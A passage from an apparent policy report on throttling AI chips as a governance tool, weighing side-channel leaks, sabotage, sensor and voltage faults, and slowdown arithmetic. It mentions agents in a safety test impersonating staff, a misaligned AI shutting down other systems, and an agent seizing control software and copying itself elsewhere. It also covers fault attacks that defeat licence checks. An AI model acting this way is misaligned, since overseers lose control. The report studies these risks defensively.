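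Fixing the clock doesn't stop GateBleed, because the delays appear at every clock speed. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious versions of the attack. The most practical complete defence is to switch the unit off whenever the processor changes programs, but this raises power use by 2 to 12%.

Nobody has shown the same attack on a GPU's tensor cores, but a limiter that reacts to the workload could leak information in a similar way. If it slowed the whole chip, every customer sharing that chip could notice the slowdown and infer that another customer had triggered the limiter.

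### Slowing someone else's chips

Anyone who can trigger a working limiter can also use it for sabotage. A competitor could slow a rival's service, and a hostile state could slow a whole country's data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a misaligned AI might use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems. Attestation and encryption do little against such attacks. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security features protect the secrecy and correctness of data but do not guarantee that the chip will stay available.

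Some attacks would not need a stolen key. If a detector slowed a chip automatically, a customer could slow everyone else on the chip by running harmless work that looked like forbidden training. Limiting only that customer's SMs would prevent this, but of the four Princeton limiters, only the one for shared memory can limit some SMs and not others.

Shared power limits have a similar weakness. *Bit2Watt* (2026) and *Rented Oscillations* (2026) study customers who use ordinary workloads to make a data centre's power use rise and fall. Both papers focus on damage to the power supply, but a customer might also push the power use of a row of servers past the level at which a system like POLCA slows other customers' work. Giving each customer a fixed power budget would prevent this, but the data centre would lose some of the spare capacity that lets it run more servers.

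### Faulty sensors and unsafe voltages

Limiters can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose a power sensor reads 20% too high on an H200 with a 700 W cap. The firmware will hold the chip to about 583 W, which would slow it by roughly 7%, based on the Erlangen test with Llama 3 8B. In a synchronised training run, every other chip would have to wait for it. A sensor that reads too low is worse if the cap is meant to restrain the chip, because the chip exceeds the cap and nobody notices.

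Designers can compare several sensors and ignore one that disagrees with the rest, but this requires extra parts and calibration. They also have to decide what the chip should do when the readings make no sense. A mechanism meant to restrain the chip should slow it down, but a hospital that depends on the chip would want it to keep running. A guaranteed minimum speed would be a compromise, although a dangerous workload could also keep running at that speed.

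Voltage errors are harder to notice. If the voltage is too low for the clock speed, a signal may not arrive before the next clock tick, and the circuit stores a wrong value. The chip may keep running and produce wrong results without warning. In training, the chips average their gradients, so one chip's error could spread to every copy of the model.

Attackers can also cause such errors deliberately. Taneja and colleagues cite attacks that used processors' own voltage and clock controls to cause faults, and one that changed a GPU's power settings to make an AI model misclassify chosen inputs. A well-timed fault might make a limiter accept an invalid licence. Petrie's design counters this with thousands of separate blocks that run their checks at random times, and with detectors that cancel a block's remaining allowance when they sense a disturbance. A false alarm would stop legitimate work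 until a new licence arrived.

The simplest protection against voltage errors is a limiter that lowers the clock speed but leaves the voltage unchanged, since a voltage that is safe at high speed is also safe at low speed. This uses more energy than lowering the voltage too, which is acceptable if a regulator uses the limiter only in emergencies. A limiter that runs every day to save electricity has to lower the voltage as well, and the circuits should enforce a minimum voltage for each clock speed that no software can override.

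## What slowing a chip does and does not prevent

If a limiter works and nobody has tampered with it, its effect on safety depends on what a slower AI system can no longer do. Ma, Forzani and colleagues treat a system's capability as proportional to both the quality of its output and how many tokens it produces per second, and they expect risk to rise with capability. A system short of hardware must either take longer, which leaves more time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model, so risk should fall either way.

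The argument for slowing chips works only if the operator cannot make up the lost speed with more chips, the harm takes enough computation for a delay to matter, and someone makes use of the delay. If the operator switches to a weaker model instead, that model must be weak enough to be safer. None of these conditions always holds.

### The arithmetic of a slowdown

An 80% cut makes a 100-day training run take 500 days, unless the operator finds five times as many chips.

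According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. About 2,900 H200s running at 40% of their peak rate could perform that many in 100 days. Throttled to a fifth of that speed, the same chips would need 500 days, and 14,600 throttled chips would need 100. Because a throttle limits operations per second and not the total that the Act counts, an operator who is willing to wait can still train the same model.

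Operators are also adding chips quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the doubling time of new AI computing capacity at nine months. A fivefold cut therefore offsets

9 months × log₂ 5 = 9 × 2.32 = about 21 months of growth.

If all current and future AI chips ran at one-fifth of their normal speed starting today, in 21 months the chips sold each quarter would again add as much usable capacity as they do now.

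The nine months in this comparison refer to the chips sold each quarter, not to all the chips in use. The growth rate also changes. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when a fivefold cut would have offset less than 11 months of growth. A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts growth in the computation used to train leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020.

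| What is growing | Growth per year | Growth that a fivefold cut offsets |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity, worldwide | 2.5 times | 21 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4 times | 14 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, worldwide | 4.6 times | 13 months |
| Computation used to train leading language models | about 5 times | 12 months |

The 500-day estimate also holds only if the operator adds no chips during the run. If the operator's capacity doubled every nine months and each new chip joined the run immediately, the run would take about 320 days with every chip slowed, or about 200 days with only the original chips slowed. The 80% figure comes from simulations, not from a real training run.

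### Harms that need speed and harms that need few tokens

Throttling a chip reduces the number of tokens a model can process per hour. It doesn't limit how many tokens the model can use on an answer, so without a deadline the model gives the same answer later. If there is a deadline, a fivefold slowdown leaves the model with a fifth of the tokens, and the effect depends on how much the task benefits from using more of them.

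McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They gave models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual and let them submit repeated answers. The last column shows the average gain across six models:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
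|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

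If each doubling of the budget added the same number of points, a fivefold cut under a deadline would lower scores by about 8 points on FrontierMath and 4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems and the models differed widely. A cut would have almost no effect on HealthBench scores.

Hacking tasks depend more on long runs. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from 71 exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system, and all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Assuming a full speed of 1,000 tokens a second, a run of that length takes 14 hours, or almost three days at a fifth of the speed. The same slowdown lengthens a 16,000-token answer from 16 seconds to 80.

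*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished runs from a hacking test and a test of investigating attacks as if each task had a budget of only $0.80. Larger budgets than this had raised success on the hacking test but had not meaningfully improved results on the investigation test. A throttle that slowed attackers and defenders equally might therefore hurt attackers more, although one test of each kind is weak evidence.

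Throttling is most useful against harms that need a lot of computation in a limited time. At a fifth of their normal speed, a thousand agents sending fraudulent messages would do the work of 200. Large training runs and the many smaller experiments behind new models would also take longer. Those experiments matter because *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs.

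Slowing experiments does not always reduce progress proportionally. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models. On a test of school mathematics, they made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. Halving the budget would therefore have reduced their gains only slightly. On harder problems, extra tokens helped the agents refine their first strategy but did not lead them to a better one.

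Throttling does not prevent harms that take only a few hundred tokens, such as revealing a password, deleting a backup or giving someone the missing step in making a poison. At 48 tokens a second, a model produces 500 tokens in about 10.4 seconds, and a fivefold slowdown raises that to about 52. Nobody is likely to step in during the extra 42 seconds. Only a filter, a refusal by the model or a complete stop would prevent these harms.

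### Is the weaker model safer?

A throttle doesn't shrink the chip's main memory, so a large model still fits and runs. An operator would switch to a weaker model only to maintain speed. In decode, where speed depends mainly on how many bytes of weights the chip reads, an operator facing a fivefold slowdown would need a model about a fifth of the size, such as one with 14 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

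Such a model may not be far behind the frontier. The 2025 list of Epoch AI's insights reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU trailed it by a year or less. The gap is smaller on larger hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put models with downloadable weights four months behind the best closed ones in June. Someone who switches to a weaker model could therefore lose an ability that appeared in the last few months, but probably not one that leading models have had for two years.

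Better algorithms further reduce what an operator loses to throttling. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If that fall came entirely from models needing less hardware, it would offset a fivefold slowdown in three to nine months. Cheaper chips and lower prices must account for part of the fall, so the offset would take longer, but the operator can benefit from better algorithms without buying more chips.

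### Adding slowed chips together

An operator can also make up for slow chips by using more of them. One example is NVIDIA's H20, which the company slowed down for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that NVIDIA sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, with the combined arithmetic capacity of about 144,000 H100s. Matching one H100 therefore takes nearly seven H20s. At the prices and power ratings listed there, those H20s cost about $80,000 and draw 2.7 kW, compared with $25,000 and 0.7 kW for the H100. That is a heavy burden for a company, but a government might accept it.

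The links between chips don't necessarily prevent an operator from making up for a throttle by using more chips, because slower chips need fewer tokens between exchanges to stay busy. If the operator spreads the same training batch over five times as many chips running at a fifth of the speed, each chip gets a fifth as many tokens, which is enough to keep it busy. Making this harder would require the link limits described earlier as well as the throttle.

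Huawei already builds large systems from weaker chips. *StrataCL* (2026) describes one that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, each of which Epoch AI counts as about 0.77 of an H100. The number of chips available still limits this approach. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

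Extra chips help less when one agent has to work through a long task step by step. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The shorter attempts compared most favorably on question-and-answer tests and least favorably on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a command line. Five slow agents working separately are therefore a poor substitute for one fast agent on tasks of the second kind. An operator could instead split one copy of the model across more chips, but each token would then require more communication between chips.

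### What the hardware cannot tell, and Heim's cautions

Like the detectors described earlier, a throttle cannot distinguish good purposes from bad ones. An agent that looks for security flaws to repair them does much the same computation as one that looks for them to break in.

AI policy researcher Lennart Heim supports governing AI through computing power, an approach that he, Anderljung and Belfield call particularly important because it is feasible (*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, 2024). But in separate writing that year, he warned that mechanisms built into chips share the weaknesses of this broader approach, including that a given AI ability requires less hardware over time. They also work only on chips that contain them, and an owner with physical access may be able to defeat them.

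The falling hardware requirement is the most serious of these problems for throttling, because no improvement to the limiter can fix it. Older chips are a problem for new circuits such as the four memory limiters, but not for clock locks, which today's GPUs already have. If total capacity doubled every nine months and every new chip had a limiter, older chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total after three years. But they would still exist, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, while Meta used only about 16,400 to train Llama 3.1 405B.

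### When a partial limit beats a shutdown

The main reply to these objections is that an authority rarely knows for certain whether an AI system is a threat. Ma, Forzani and colleagues consider a full shutdown suitable for a certain and severe threat, and a graded limit suitable when the system's intentions are unclear. The authority can start with a mild limit, tighten it as evidence comes in, and lift it if the suspicion was wrong.

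This reply is strongest for mild limits. Slowing a legitimate job by 80% wastes 80% as much computing time as shutting it down for the same period, so it saves little.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify slowing a job rather than stopping it. If halving the job's speed removed half the expected harm and caused half the disruption of stopping it, then whenever halving the speed was worthwhile, stopping the job would be twice as worthwhile. Slowing it is better only if the first part of the slowdown removes most of the danger, or if the last part causes most of the disruption. A hospital, for example, could cope with slow answers much better than with none.

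An authority can lift a shutdown as well as a throttle. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a stopped run can usually resume from the latest copy. Being able to lift a throttle is a bigger advantage for services that people depend on from minute to minute than for training.

### Three cases

Suppose an authority suspects that a data centre is running a forbidden training run. The run needs another 12 days at full speed, and the investigation will take 20. To keep the run from finishing first, the authority must hold its speed below

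days left at full speed ÷ days needed to investigate = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

At 40% of full speed, the run would need 30 days, which leaves a margin. An innocent operator would lose 12 days of work, compared with 20 under a shutdown. Throttling is the better first step here if the authority can estimate how much of the run is left. With one day left, the authority would have to hold the chips below 5% of full speed, and it might as well stop them. Stopping them is also safer if the unfinished model is already dangerous, or if the operator could copy it and finish training elsewhere. Once investigators confirm that the run is forbidden, slowing it serves no further purpose.

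Throttling is less effective against a misbehaving agent on a shared server. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026, in which AI agents in another organisation's safety test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. They accessed no private data. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and spends a third of its time waiting for websites to respond, slowing the chip fivefold would still leave it taking about 55 actions an hour, because the waiting time doesn't change. A person who can review 60 actions an hour could then keep up, but any one of those actions might do the harm. Most limits would also slow the work of every other customer on the chip.

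Shutting down the server would stop the agent, but it would also stop everyone else's work. Usually the operator's best option is to end only the agent's program and cancel its passwords, rather than shut down the server or slow its chips. Hardware controls become important if the agent has taken over the software that would do this. Shutting down the server is then safer than slowing its chips, because a slowed agent with that much control could still copy itself to another machine.

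In the third case, several large AI companies agree to slow down together. Few would agree to a full shutdown, because it would cut off their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a reliable last resort when every chip is in a monitored facility, because the operator can cut the power from a single point. They expect methods that let permitted work continue to attract more political support. A shared speed limit on training chips is one such method.

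But the companies would keep buying chips. If their capacity doubled every nine months, a limit of one-fifth would have to fall to one-tenth after nine months and one-twentieth after 18 to hold total computation steady. The companies would be paying for hardware that sat mostly idle. Limiting the number of chips or the total computation would be simpler. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button", similarly recommends limiting the size of chip groups only alongside measures that track or limit total computation over time.

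A shared limit also makes cheating more rewarding. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If everyone else ran at a fifth of full speed, 10,000 hidden H100s at full speed would do as much computation as 50,000 throttled ones. A shutdown would give a cheater an even greater advantage, so both kinds of agreement depend on finding hidden chips.

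The companies would also need a plan for ending the slowdown. If they quadrupled their chip capacity over 18 months and then lifted a fivefold limit all at once, they would have 20 times the usable computing power they had just after the limit took effect. Better algorithms developed in the meantime would add to the jump. Lifting the limit in steps would spread out the increase, but only if every company followed the agreed steps.
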